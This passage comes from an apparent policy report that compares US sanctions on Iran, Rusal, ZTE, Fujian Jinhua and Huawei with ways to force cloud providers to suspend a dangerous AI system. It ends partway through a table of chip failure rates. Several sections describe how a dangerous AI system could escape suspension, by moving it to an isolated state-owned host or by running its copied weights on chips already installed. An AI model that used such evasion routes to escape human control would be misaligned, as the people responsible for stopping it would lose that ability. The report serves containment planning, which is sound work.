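The results for exposed firms support the chokepoint view. Total and Maersk decided in just over a week, tankers avoided Rizhao within days, and the reaction to the Russia order took weeks. A cloud provider in Case A or Case C could therefore expect questions from its foreign banks almost as soon as Washington made a public threat. The provider would have to drop one customer but could keep the rest of its business, so the demand would be more like the one Elaf accepted than the one Iran resisted for years.

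Applying the Iran record to AI is an inference, and it depends on the provider being free to choose whether to comply. Firms in that record mostly gave up trade with Iran, and their own governments either agreed or did little to stop them. A non-cooperating state would be protecting the AI system directly. Before Beijing ordered companies in May 2026 not to comply with the US sanctions on Hengli and four other refiners, Chinese firms could usually follow US sanctions without breaking an order at home.

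A provider whose bank closes its account loses a way to receive foreign income, but it can still pay for electricity and staff in local currency, so its machines can keep running.

Oil sanctions can work even when some oil gets through. Halving Iran's exports cost its government billions of dollars a month. But if 19 of 20 possible hosts refuse a dangerous AI system and the last one accepts it, the system keeps running. China's small independent refineries, known as teapots, took several years to replace Iran's lost customers because they needed ships, ports and storage for more than a million barrels a day. But an AI operator who already had a copy of the model and access to spare chips could move to another host in days.

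Using Kunlun as a model, a determined government might set aside one state-owned hosting firm with no foreign customers or dollar accounts, and move the system there when Washington began threatening the larger providers. Those providers could then truthfully say that they had complied. Washington's best chance would be to act before the move, while the system was still hosted by a firm with foreign customers or dollar accounts to lose.

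## Rusal, 2018: sanctions that changed a company's ownership

The Iran campaign mostly pushed foreign firms out of a market. The 2018 sanctions on Rusal, a Russian aluminium producer, had a more intrusive result because they changed the company's ownership and governance. Its main owner gave up his majority stake in the parent company, the group accepted directors whom OFAC had vetted, and American officials began receiving its board minutes. The process took 296 days, and Washington softened the sanctions after 17 days.

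### Seventeen days in April

On 6 April 2018, OFAC put the Russian businessman Oleg Deripaska on the SDN List, along with six other businessmen and 12 companies they owned or controlled. According to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Designates Russian Oligarchs, Officials, and Entities* (2018), he had acted for a senior Russian official and operated in Russia's energy sector. He owned about 70 per cent of En+, a Jersey holding company. En+ controlled Rusal, which made about 7 per cent of the world's aluminium, and owned EuroSibEnergo, which generated about 9 per cent of Russia's electricity. OFAC listed all three companies because of who owned them, and did not accuse Rusal itself of misconduct.

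The Treasury warned foreigners that they could face sanctions for knowingly facilitating significant transactions for anyone on the new list. It also issued two general licences that day. Licence 12 gave Americans until 5 June to wind down existing contracts with the companies, but they had to pay anything they owed into frozen accounts in the United States (OFAC, 2021). Rusal could therefore deliver metal to an American customer but could not spend the payment. Licence 13 gave investors until 7 May to sell their shares and bonds in En+, Rusal and GAZ, Deripaska's vehicle maker, to buyers outside the United States.

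On Monday 9 April, Rusal's shares lost about half their value in Hong Kong, and the company warned that it might default on some of its debts. Russian shares in general fell sharply, according to Gibson Dunn (2018), an American law firm.

On Tuesday, the London Metal Exchange announced that from 17 April it would not accept Rusal's metal into its warehouses unless the metal's owner could show that this would not breach the sanctions. Metal that can be delivered to the exchange is easy to sell or borrow against, and Rusal's new output lost that advantage. The same day, the chief executive of Glencore, a Swiss trading company that was a shareholder in Rusal and a major customer, resigned from Rusal's board. On Friday 13 April, the mining company Rio Tinto said it would declare force majeure on some contracts, meaning that events beyond its control excused it from fulfilling them.

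The sanctions threatened European factories through Rusal's Aughinish refinery in Ireland, which supplied other companies' smelters in Europe with alumina, the powder used to make aluminium. A smelter can't easily shut down until a legal dispute ends, because the molten metal in its cells hardens if they stay off for more than a few hours, and restarting them is slow and expensive. On 19 April, aluminium briefly passed $2,700 a tonne, roughly a third above its price before the sanctions and its highest since 2011.

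On Monday 23 April, the Treasury extended the deadline for winding down business with Rusal from 5 June to 23 October and said for the first time that Rusal could escape the sanctions if Deripaska gave up control. Bloomberg's *U.S. Softens Stance on Rusal Sanctions; Aluminum Plunges* (2018) reported a record fall in the aluminium price. Rusal's shares rose 17.7 per cent in Moscow, while those of its American rival Alcoa fell 13.5 per cent, according to *US extends deadline for Rusal sanctions, aluminum prices dive*. IntelliNews' *US relaxes Rusal sanctions in surprise move* reported that Rusal's shares opened 34 per cent higher in Hong Kong the next morning.

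Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin attributed the extension to the "impact on our partners and allies", as quoted in CM Trade Law's *RUSAL Receives Extended General License from OFAC* (2018). European governments had lobbied for the delay, according to The Moscow Times' *US to Lift Sanctions From Aluminium Giant Rusal*. The Treasury later acknowledged that without its licences, Rusal subsidiaries in the United States, Ireland, Sweden, Jamaica and Guinea would have faced "imminent closure".

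### Nine months of licences

Licence 14, issued on 23 April, extended the deadline and allowed the "maintenance" of contracts already in force on 6 April as well as winding them down, so customers could keep buying under them. Americans no longer had to put their payments to Rusal into frozen accounts (Cleary Trade Watch, 2018). OFAC also promised not to impose secondary sanctions on foreigners for doing what the licence let Americans do. Money already frozen stayed frozen, although Rusal could use it for licensed business. En+ and EuroSibEnergo got a similar licence, number 16, on 4 June, the day before their first one ran out.

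OFAC then extended both licences five times. The dates below come from its *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 14 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021) and *Publication of Ukraine-Related Web General License 16 and Subsequent Iterations* (2021).

| Issued | Licence | Companies | Expiry date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 April 2018 | 12 | All 12 listed companies | 5 June 2018 |
| 23 April | 14 | Rusal | 23 October |
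| 4 June | 16 | En+, EuroSibEnergo | 23 October |
| 21 September | 14A, 16A | All three | 12 November |
| 12 October | 14B, 16B | All three | 12 December |
| 9 November | 14C, 16C | All three | 7 January 2019 |
| 7 December | 14D, 16D | All three | 21 January |
| 16 January 2019 | 14E, 16E | All three | 28 January |

OFAC also extended Licence 13, for selling shares and bonds, moving its first deadline from 7 May to 6 June, then to 5 August and 23 October, according to the texts in OFAC's *Authorizing Certain Activities Involving GAZ Group* (2021).

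From September the Treasury kept the extensions short and tied them to the negotiations. It granted the first "to allow sufficient time for review" of the companies' proposals (U.S. Treasury, *OFAC Extends Expiration Date of General Licenses Related to EN+ and RUSAL*, 2018). Rusal could still earn money, but a customer planning next year's purchases couldn't be sure that buying from Rusal would still be safe in six weeks. That uncertainty gave the companies a reason to keep negotiating even though the sanctions barely restricted their existing trade.

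### The terms of removal

Greg Barker, a former British energy minister who chaired En+, led the talks for the companies. The U.S. Treasury (2018) set out the agreement in a letter to congressional leaders on 19 December 2018. The agreement remains binding while Deripaska is on the SDN List.

**Ownership.** Deripaska's stake in En+ had to fall from about 70 per cent to 44.95 per cent, and he may never increase it. At 50 per cent or more, OFAC's ownership rule would have kept En+ blocked. The reduction had three parts:

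- VTB, a Russian state bank, took over En+ shares that companies controlled by Deripaska had pledged to it as security for their debts.
- Glencore exchanged its shares in Rusal for shares in En+.
- Deripaska gave some shares to a charitable foundation.

Deripaska received no cash for any of this, and his future dividends go into a blocked account. En+ kept control of Rusal with a 56.88 per cent stake, so his indirect share of Rusal's profits was still about a quarter.

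Oleg Deripaska may vote no more than 35 per cent of En+'s shares. A trust votes his other 9.95 per cent and must side with the majority of the shares held by everyone else. If all the other shareholders opposed him, he would lose by 65 to 35. Shareholders with family or professional ties to him had to hand their votes to an independent third party, as did VTB for the shares it took over.

Eight of En+'s 12 directors had to be independent of Deripaska, up from three before the sanctions, and half the board had to be American or British. Deripaska could nominate up to four directors, but they could not sit on the audit and nominations committees. Rusal's board shrank from 18 members to 14, of whom eight were independent, and Deripaska could appoint none of them. OFAC vetted both boards. Rusal's chairman, Matthias Warnig, had to leave, and his successor, Jean-Pierre Thomas, also resigned in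 line with OFAC's demands, according to Courthouse News.

En+ and Rusal must certify every month that they are complying and send OFAC their board minutes and quarterly reports. They must audit their dealings with Deripaska and show that those dealings have ended or give him no control. They must also tell OFAC immediately about changes to their boards, the relevant shareholdings or their constitutions. If the companies break the terms, OFAC can put them back on the sanctions list.

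### The votes in Congress

A 2017 law gives Congress 30 days to object before a president significantly eases sanctions on Russia. The Senate Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, introduced a resolution against the deal on 4 January 2019. He complains in the Congressional Record (2019) that the Treasury sent its notice just as members were leaving for the holidays, and calls Deripaska a "trusted agent" of Vladimir Putin.

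On 16 January, the Senate voted 57 to 42 in favour of advancing the resolution, three votes short of the 60 it needed. Eleven Republicans joined the Democrats in favour. The House of Representatives passed its own resolution the next day by 362 votes to 53, but this had no legal effect without the Senate. OFAC removed the three companies from the SDN List on 27 January, one day before their last licences would have expired, but kept Deripaska on it.

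### Did Deripaska lose control?

Critics of the agreement had several good points. Deripaska was still by far the largest shareholder in En+, and he, his foundation and people close to him together still owned more than half of it. VTB ended up with more than a fifth of En+. The Russian state controlled VTB, which was itself under narrower American sanctions, and OFAC had listed VTB's president, Andrey Kostin, on the same day as Deripaska. Although Deripaska received no cash, the transfer to VTB presumably reduced his companies' debt to the bank.

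The US Treasury answered that owning shares no longer meant being able to vote them. VTB and Deripaska's associates couldn't vote with him because independent trustees held their votes. The Treasury told Congress that OFAC could sanction a supposedly independent director who took instructions from Deripaska, on the grounds of supporting a blocked person. It would also check the companies' monthly certificates against the US government's own information. The Treasury added that the companies had never been the main target, and that the sanctions had achieved their aim of separating them from Deripaska.

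The Treasury had the stronger case on voting power, but it is harder to establish whether Deripaska kept his influence. According to a commentary published with *Agreement Between En+ Group PLC, UC Rusal, and OFAC*, the letter to Congress suggests that an attempt by Deripaska to "influence" the companies might be a breach, whereas the signed contract seems to forbid only control. OFAC could count votes and read minutes, but no certificate could rule out a private conversation between Deripaska and a manager who had worked for him for years.

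Verifying an AI system's suspension would leave similar doubts, with less room for error, because even a little continued computation by a dangerous system might be intolerable. OFAC accepted some uncertainty about Deripaska because it could tolerate his keeping a little influence.

### The lesson for suspension

The Rusal case is encouraging evidence that a large firm will give up a powerful person to save itself. Its managers and minority shareholders had no need to defend Deripaska's majority stake, and they petitioned for removal from the list soon after sanctions were imposed. Dropping one dangerous customer would be much simpler for a cloud provider than reorganising two boards. Much of the 296 days went on negotiating share transfers and finding directors. A suspension requires neither, so a willing provider would need less time.

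However, the provider's government might not let it comply. Moscow is not known to have ordered Rusal to refuse the terms. Prime Minister Dmitry Medvedev told his ministers to prepare help for the sanctioned companies, but a Russian state bank took over some of Deripaska's shares, and it is unlikely to have done so against the Kremlin's wishes. The deal also served Russian interests by saving jobs and exports and leaving the smelters in Russia. In Case A, by contrast, Beijing would be protecting what Washington wanted to stop.

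Rusal also kept producing aluminium while it negotiated, and its 2018 output was slightly higher than in 2017. The Treasury wanted the plants to stay open because its quarrel was with their owner. In an AI emergency, the machines would be the problem, and a licence copied from General Licence 14 would let foreign companies go on maintaining and paying for the provider's data centres, including the racks that ran the dangerous system. To prevent that, OFAC would have to exclude the operator's accounts by name or make the licence conditional on the suspension. Its short extensions for Rusal suggest that it could manage a conditional licence, though it would need to check compliance within hours or days instead of once a month.

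The damage to third parties is harder to avoid through better design. OFAC listed Rusal knowing that it was one of the world's largest aluminium producers, issued licences the same day to limit disruption, and still had to back down within 17 days. If sanctions on a large cloud provider disrupted its foreign customers, their governments would call Washington immediately, as European governments did in 2018. American officials have since been more cautious about sanctioning companies of that size. The threat to relist Rusal has the same weakness, because relisting the company could cause another aluminium crisis.

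Washington might keep sanctions in place for longer if the AI system was doing more harm than they were, and it could announce that intention before imposing them. But a provider's lawyers would know that Washington issued a generous licence within three weeks of sanctioning Rusal. If they expected the same, they could reasonably advise the provider to leave the system running and wait.

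## Chip and supplier cut-offs: ZTE, Fujian Jinhua and Huawei

Rusal could go on making aluminium under sanctions because it owned its mines and smelters. A company that builds its products from American parts is more exposed. In 2018, 24 days after the US government cut it off from American suppliers, the Chinese telecoms company ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped. Later that year Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory-chip maker, lost its suppliers just before it finished its first factory. Huawei, which is much larger than either, has been under American export controls since May 2019 and now makes AI chips that compete with Nvidia's.

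### How the foreign direct product rule works

Ordinary US export controls cover goods leaving the United States, as well as foreign goods if controlled American parts make up more than a set share of their value, usually 25 per cent. The foreign direct product rule goes further and can require a Taiwanese company to get an American licence before selling a Taiwanese chip that contains no American parts and never enters the United States.

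The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* contains several versions of the rule. A seller applies any of them through a sequence of tests:

1. **How was the item made?** It passes this test if it is the direct product of specified US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant whose essential equipment is. Testing machines count as essential equipment.
2. **What is it?** Some versions cover only sensitive goods, such as AI chips or chip-making tools. Others cover anything that passes the first test.
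3. **Who is it for?** Depending on the version, this means a particular company or a particular country. The company may be the buyer, a middleman or the final user.
4. **What is it for?** A few versions depend on the use, such as running a supercomputer in China.
5. **Does the sale need a licence?** Passing the earlier tests only brings the item under US rules. Other provisions determine whether this sale needs a licence, and BIS then grants or refuses it.

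Suppose Huawei designs a five-dollar Wi-Fi chip and asks the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make it. The chip has no American parts, so the 25 per cent rule doesn't apply. But TSMC uses American machines to make and inspect its chips, so the chip meets the first test of the foreign direct product rule. Some versions of that rule cover only sensitive items, which a Wi-Fi chip isn't. Huawei's entry on the Entity List, however, carries a "footnote 1", which extends the rule to items of every kind. Because TSMC knows Huawei is the buyer, it needs an American licence, which BIS would probably refuse. If an unlisted Chinese phone maker ordered the same chip for its own phones, TSMC could normally sell it without a licence.

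The main versions that affect Chinese technology companies are these:

| Version | Foreign-made goods covered | What triggers it |
|---|---|---|
| Footnote 1 | Anything made with the specified US technology or equipment | A deal involving a company with this footnote, mainly Huawei and its affiliates |
| Footnote 4 | The same, with a slightly longer list of US technology | A deal involving a company with this footnote, mainly Chinese supercomputing and AI firms |
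| Footnote 5 | Most chip-making tools | A deal involving a chip maker with this footnote, or certain plants that make advanced chips |
| Chip-making tools | A narrower set of sensitive tools | Delivery to China or another country under a US arms embargo |
| Supercomputers | Anything made with the specified US technology or equipment | Building, running or repairing a supercomputer in China |
| Advanced computing | AI chips above a performance threshold, and computers containing them | Delivery anywhere in the world |

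The footnotes matter because an ordinary Entity Listing does not cover many foreign-made goods. When BIS listed the cloud company Megaspeed in November 2026 without a footnote, the former White House official Chris McGuire argued that the listing would hardly affect its purchases of Nvidia's processors, most of which TSMC makes in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that the advanced computing rule covers those processors wherever TSMC makes them. If so, the missing footnote only lets Megaspeed buy weaker foreign-made processors, networking chips and other data-centre hardware.

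The advanced computing rule applies worldwide but doesn't require a licence for every sale. In January 2025, the Biden administration added a worldwide licence requirement for advanced chips, according to Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025). The Trump administration declined to enforce that requirement and replaced it on 19 November 2026 with requirements for particular countries, data centres and manufacturers. Sellers now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that rents more than a set amount of computing power to Chinese companies, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

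The 2025 rule also included a version of the FDPR for AI models. If a foreign data centre full of controlled chips produced the weights of a sufficiently powerful model, the United States would have treated those weights as a product of American technology, wherever they went. BIS removed this version in November 2026. If BIS had kept it, it would have restricted sending the weights to somebody else, but a host that kept running them where they were would not obviously have needed a licence.

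Listed companies may also be able to buy through unlisted subsidiaries. The 2025 affiliates rule would extend the restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed firms, but BIS suspended it as part of a deal with China. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026) reports that BIS has extended the suspension by two months.

### Why the rule needs TSMC, ASML and their governments

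The rule works in Taiwan because TSMC chooses to obey it, since American inspectors can't stop shipments leaving a factory there. TSMC has good reason to obey, because it needs American machines, spare parts and design software, and in 2019 it earned about 60 per cent of its revenue from North American customers, against roughly 14 per cent from Huawei. Taiwan's government also relies on the United States for its defence. In June 2025 Taiwan added Huawei and the Chinese chip maker SMIC to its own export-control list.

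A manufacturer that tries to comply can still be deceived about who its customer is. In 2024, researchers who took apart a Huawei AI processor found a piece of silicon made by TSMC, apparently ordered through an intermediary, the Chinese chip designer Sophgo. The Center for Strategic and International Studies, an American think tank, later reported that TSMC had made more than two million such pieces. The FDPR usually depends on what the seller knows or has strong reason to suspect, so a false customer name can defeat it. BIS has since told manufacturers to presume that certain advanced chips are for AI data centres unless there is evidence otherwise, and Holland & Knight report that the November 2026 rule leaves manufacturers fewer ways to rebut that presumption.

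The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. The Dutch government has not let it ship any to China. Restricting ASML's older machines took longer. The United States imposed its own broad controls in October 2022, the Netherlands and Japan agreed to follow in early 2023, and their rules took effect between July and September of that year. ASML still earned more than a third of its 2024 revenue from China, mostly from machines the controls didn't cover.

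In principle, the United States could have acted without its allies. Its rules of December 2024 cover foreign tools that contain even one chip that was American-designed or made on American equipment, and BIS tells sellers to treat any chip in a tool as a warning sign. Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory* concludes that the rules reach virtually every chip-making tool in the world. But BIS exempted companies in some allied countries, and one provision on lithography does not apply if the exporting country has its own export controls on the machine. These exemptions make sense because BIS depends on the Dutch and Japanese authorities to check shipments and punish smugglers. They also let an ally that disagrees about the danger slow the whole measure down.

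### ZTE: from order to halt in 24 days

In March 2017, ZTE admitted to supplying Iranian phone networks with American equipment in breach of US sanctions. It paid $892 million, and BIS agreed to suspend a seven-year ban on ZTE's purchases of American goods as long as the company kept to the settlement. ZTE also told officials that it had disciplined the employees responsible, or soon would. But it had paid them bonuses, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018).

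| Date in 2018 | Days since the order | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 15 April | 0 | BIS activates the ban, known as a denial order |
| 9 May | 24 | ZTE announces that its main operations have ceased |
| 13 May | 28 | President Trump says he is working with President Xi to get ZTE back into business |
| 7 June | 53 | The Commerce Department announces a settlement |
| 2 July | 78 | BIS allows limited business with ZTE for a month |
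| 13 July | 89 | BIS lifts the ban |

The ban covered even common components and commercial software, according to *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018). ZTE's phones used Qualcomm processors and Google's version of Android, and its network equipment used American optical parts. American suppliers provided only a minority of its components, but ZTE couldn't sell phones without processors. By early May, it had begun suspending sales, according to Telecompaper's *ZTE suspends operations in face of US ban*. On 9 May, ZTE told the Hong Kong stock exchange that its "major operating activities" had ceased (DW, *Chinese telecoms giant ZTE fears collapse*), although it still had enough cash to pay its bills.

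ZTE is the closest known example of an American supplier cut-off stopping a large foreign company within weeks. But the cut-off took more than three weeks to have that effect, which would miss a 72-hour deadline. ZTE stopped making and selling new equipment, but no phone network it had already built is known to have shut down because of the ban. BIS's temporary permission in July let companies keep maintaining these networks, according to Thompson Hine SmarTrade (2018).

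ZTE's rescue came through the two presidents. Trump wrote on 13 May that the ban had eliminated too many Chinese jobs and that he had told the Commerce Department to fix the problem. His trade adviser Peter Navarro later described the rescue as a personal favour to Xi. Many members of Congress were furious, and the Senate passed a measure in June to restore the ban, but negotiators from the two chambers dropped it the following month.

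Under the terms it accepted, ZTE paid a further $1 billion, put $400 million in escrow at an American bank, and replaced its entire board and senior leadership. It also agreed to let a team of compliance officers chosen by BIS and answerable to it work inside the company for ten years. BIS suspended a new ban for the same ten years and can activate it if ZTE breaks the rules again. ZTE lost about 7.8 billion yuan ($1.1 billion) in the first half of 2018, including the new fine.

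The Commerce Department said it wanted the settlement to change ZTE's behaviour, and ZTE did the specific things the department asked for. But as with Rusal, the deal suited the home government. Beijing wanted ZTE saved, and ZTE didn't have to give up anything Beijing was determined to keep.

Earlier in the dispute, in March 2016, BIS first put ZTE on the Entity List, then issued a temporary licence within weeks that let suppliers keep selling to it. BIS renewed the licence for a few months at a time while ZTE cooperated with investigators, and removed the company from the list after the 2017 settlement. Like Rusal's short extensions, this is a precedent for a licence tied to a suspension.

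### Fujian Jinhua: a factory that lost its engineers

Fujian Jinhua was a state-backed company trying to bring China into the market for DRAM, the memory chips that computers use while running. According to Lawfare, the American memory maker Micron accused Jinhua and its Taiwanese partner, UMC, of hiring away Micron engineers in Taiwan, who took about 900 files with them.

BIS gave a broader reason for the listing, saying that Jinhua's output would probably be based on American technology and would threaten the survival of American memory makers, on which the US military relied (U.S. Department of Commerce, *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd*, 2018). The listing took effect on 30 October 2018, one day after the announcement. BIS would normally refuse suppliers a licence to ship Jinhua any item subject to US export rules (International Trade Compliance Update, 2018).

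Jinhua had nearly finished a $5.65 billion factory and had begun trial production, according to the South China Morning Post. Most of its equipment came from the American companies Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor. In DW's *US bans sales to Fujian Jinhua*, chip analyst Linley Gwennap called it "pretty much impossible" to build a leading plant without them.

Equipment suppliers' engineers spend months at a new chip factory installing the machines and adjusting them until enough of the chips work. Press reports at the time said that the American suppliers' engineers left Jinhua within days. UMC suspended its development work for Jinhua on 31 October. By early 2019, reports said that Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would stop production by March. It did not enter the world memory market as planned, although trade reports several years later said it was making modest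 quantities of older memory chips.

Jinhua already had many of the machines it needed, so much of the damage came from losing outside expertise. A data centre still under construction might be similarly vulnerable if its foreign contractors left, but one that its operators have already run for two years depends much less on outsiders.

The US government never told Jinhua what it could do to get off the list. In February 2024, a few months after Jinhua settled with Micron, an American judge acquitted the company of conspiring to steal Micron's secrets, but BIS still didn't remove it. The case therefore shows that a listing can stop a project, but not whether Jinhua would have obeyed a demand.

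### Huawei: sixteen months of warning

BIS listed Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on 16 May 2019. US prosecutors had accused the company of deceiving banks about its business in Iran, and American officials feared that Beijing could use Huawei's network equipment for spying. Four days after the listing, BIS issued a temporary general licence for maintaining existing networks and phones, partly because rural American phone companies used Huawei equipment. It kept extending the licence until August 2020.

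The listing hurt Huawei's phone sales outside China, because Google could no longer supply its apps for new models. But TSMC, Huawei's most important supplier, could keep making chips that Huawei had designed, because their American content was below 25 per cent. Huawei used the time to stockpile. By the end of 2019 its inventories were worth 167 billion yuan (about $23 billion), 73 per cent more than a year earlier.

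BIS closed the gap in two steps. On 15 May 2020, it applied the FDPR to chips that Huawei had designed and that foreign factories made with American equipment. Factories could still deliver chips already in production for 120 days, until mid-September. TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei at once and spent the summer completing old ones. Huawei could still buy standard chips designed by other companies, such as Taiwan's MediaTek. On 17 August, BIS extended the rule to any item made with the specified American technology if Huawei was a party to the deal. BIS gives the history of this rule, known as the footnote 1 rule, in its published answers to exporters.

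Sixteen months therefore passed between the listing and TSMC's last lawful deliveries. In November 2020, Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, to a group of dealers and a company backed by the Shenzhen city government. Honor could then buy American chips again because it no longer belonged to a company on the Entity List. Like the Rizhao oil terminal, Honor kept operating under new owners while its former owner remained under restrictions.

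BIS also allowed many sales to continue. Between November 2020 and April 2021 it approved licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to documents released by a congressional committee. Suppliers don't always use the full value of a licence, so actual sales were probably much lower. BIS let Qualcomm sell 4G phone chips to Huawei until it revoked that permission in May 2024.

The effect on Huawei's revenue shows how long the stockpile delayed the damage:

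| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Main events |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | |
| 2019 | 859 | Entity Listing in May |
| 2020 | 891 | FDPR extended in May and August; Honor sold in November |
| 2021 | 637 | First full year without TSMC's chips or Honor |
| 2022 | 642 | |
| 2023 | 704 | New phone with a Chinese-made processor |
| 2024 | 862 | |
| 2025 | More than 880 | |

Huawei's revenue rose in the year of the listing and the year after, then fell by 29 per cent in 2021, partly because it had sold Honor. Huawei's phone business shrank drastically, but the company remained profitable and kept spending more than a fifth of its revenue on research.

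In late August 2023, Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a phone whose main processor SMIC had made in China using a 7-nanometre process without an EUV machine. TSMC had offered comparable technology about five years earlier, so Huawei was still well behind. But it had become a major phone maker again less than three years after losing TSMC as a supplier.

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026) reports that Huawei expects its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, based on orders from companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent. Huawei reportedly aims to make about 750,000 of its 950PR processors in 2026. In June 2025, the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that Huawei would make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. If it sold that many, its reported 2025 revenue would imply an average price of $37,500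 a chip, so Kessler's estimate may have been too low.

The controls still limit Huawei. SMIC gets far fewer working chips from each silicon wafer than TSMC does, and Tom's Hardware expects production to fall short of demand. But Huawei says it has deployed more than 1,000 large clusters of an earlier chip, the Ascend 910C, and that the Ascend 960 will be ready in early 2027, three quarters ahead of schedule, according to City News Service's *Huawei Accelerates Ascend AI Chip Roadmap as Super-Node Deployments Scale Up* (2026). Nvidia's chief executive says his company's share of the Chinese market for AI chips has fallen to zero. Beijing's pressure on Chinese companies to buy local chips contributed to that fall, as well as the American controls.

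Unlike ZTE, Huawei didn't replace its board on American orders or accept monitors from BIS, and it kept selling 5G networks. Its finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, admitted in 2021 to making false statements to a bank, in a deal that let her return to China from Canada, but the company stayed on the Entity List. Washington also never published terms that Huawei could meet to be removed. Trump suggested in 2019 that Huawei might form part of a trade agreement, which gave the company even less reason to think that its own conduct would determine whether it was removed.

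Huawei also runs one of China's largest cloud businesses. The listing restricted what that business could buy but didn't require Huawei to end any customer's computing job, and there is no sign that Huawei ended any to please the US government.

### Chip-design software in 2025

Engineers need specialised software to arrange the billions of parts on a modern chip. Two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence, and an American-based arm of Germany's Siemens supply most of the software that Chinese chip designers use. In late May 2025, BIS sent each of them an "is informed" letter requiring licences for sales to China. Cadence received its letter on 23 May and Synopsys on 29 May. Synopsys told its staff in China to stop sales and services and take no new orders.

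BIS withdrew the requirement on 2 July, less than six weeks after the first letter, as part of a wider truce that also covered Chinese rare earths. The suppliers then began restoring access. BIS had imposed the requirement to put pressure on Beijing, and had not accused Chinese design companies of anything they could correct.

The episode was probably too short to show how much damage a lasting cut-off would do. Designing an advanced chip often takes more than a year, and customers could keep using software they had already installed and paid for. But much of this software needs a digital key that expires. Since December 2024, BIS has treated supplying a new key as a new export of the software, as Mondaq's *BIS Issues Sweeping Additional Restrictions On Semiconductors And Advanced Computing* explains. A supplier can therefore disable installed software by not renewing its key, while a chip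 maker ordinarily can't disable a chip it has sold.

### Why the outcomes differed

ZTE had almost no time to prepare, because the ban took effect the day BIS signed it. It soon ran short of parts it couldn't replace. Huawei had a year between its listing and the first serious restriction on TSMC, followed by four more months of deliveries. Jinhua couldn't have protected itself by stockpiling, because it still needed months of skilled work.

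The companies also had very different access to substitutes. Huawei already employed thousands of chip designers, developed its own phone software after losing Google's, and eventually found a Chinese manufacturer. ZTE relied on other companies for much of this technology, and Jinhua had no quick replacement for American tools. State money helped when there was something to buy, so Shenzhen could help to purchase Honor and state funds could pay for SMIC to expand. Jinhua's state funding couldn't bring American engineers back to its factory.

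Of the three companies, only ZTE received terms for ending its cut-off. Huawei had good reason to expect the same penalty whether or not it complied, so investing in substitutes was its best course. Its recovery is strong evidence that companies adapt to a permanent cut-off, and supports the workaround view to that extent. But it gives little evidence of whether Huawei would have refused one clear request if complying would have restored its access to TSMC, because nobody offered it that choice.

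If cut off, a cloud provider in Case A would be in a position closer to Huawei's. Its installed chips could last for years, and it can buy some replacements from Huawei itself. But Washington would be asking for one clear act and could offer to cancel the cut-off in return, as it did for ZTE. The provider might accept to secure future supplies, even if its existing machines still worked well.

That offer could be more persuasive to the data centre's owner in Case C. Chinese chips are an alternative, but SMIC can't yet make enough of them to supply customers in China. The US government would have to make the threat through Nvidia and TSMC, both of which have strong reasons to obey. The owner would have to choose between running one customer's AI system and receiving the next delivery of chips.

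The ZTE case also partly shows how a suspension could be checked. ZTE, a Chinese company, let monitors chosen by the US government watch its operations from inside, and Beijing tolerated it. But agreement on the monitors took 53 days and came after ZTE's operations had stopped, at a time when both presidents wanted a settlement.

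## What a cut-off does to an AI system already running

ZTE stopped making and selling equipment within weeks of losing its American suppliers, but the phone networks it had already built kept working. A cut-off would similarly leave an AI system with the chips already delivered, because a ban on sales stops only future deliveries. A supplier can, however, immediately end a continuing service such as a rented server, an email account or a software subscription.

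An AI model can be either a service or a good. Someone who sends questions to a model on the developer's servers receives a service, which is why Anthropic could withdraw two models from everyone within hours in June 2026. An operator with its own copy of the weights has something more like a good, because the developer can't take it back.

American rules sometimes try to control a service by restricting goods. One example is BIS's November 2026 licence rule for data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Holland & Knight give a limit equivalent to roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. A data centre above that limit may struggle to get more chips, but the licence requirement doesn't make it cut off customers using the chips it already has.

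### How long installed chips would last

The best public figures on chip failures come from training runs, because engineers log every fault that interrupts one. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's report on its Llama 3 models, covers 54 days of training on 16,384 H100 chips. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions. Faulty processors caused 148 of them, and faults in the chips' attached memory caused 72. As a yearly rate, that is:

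(148 + 72) ÷ 16,384 × (365 ÷ 54) ≈ 9 per cent

Meta's figures are slightly inconsistent. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) repeats Meta's statement that processor faults caused 30.1 per cent of the interruptions, which would be 126 faults instead of 148. That would lower the yearly rate to about 8 per cent.

Newer data suggest a much lower rate. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) describes a training job on about 32,000 chips that had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers per day. Faults in the chips and their memory caused about 31.5 per cent of the interruptions. If each server held eight chips, about 3.3 per cent of the chips had such a fault each year. The engineers had already fixed some common problems and quickly isolated malfunctioning chips.

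Older clusters lost chips faster. The one that trained BLOOM, an open model released in 2022, lost one or two of its 384 chips a week, according to *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024). That is around 20 per cent a year.

The two rates based on interruptions probably overstate permanent losses, because a restart clears some faults and one bad machine can cause several interruptions. In the 32,000-chip job, engineers traced 37 interruptions of one type to seven machines. But these runs lasted only weeks or months, and chips may fail more often as they age.

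The table applies each rate to a cluster of 10,000 chips whose owner can't buy replacements.

| Years after the ban | Chips left at 3.3% a year | At 9% | At 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
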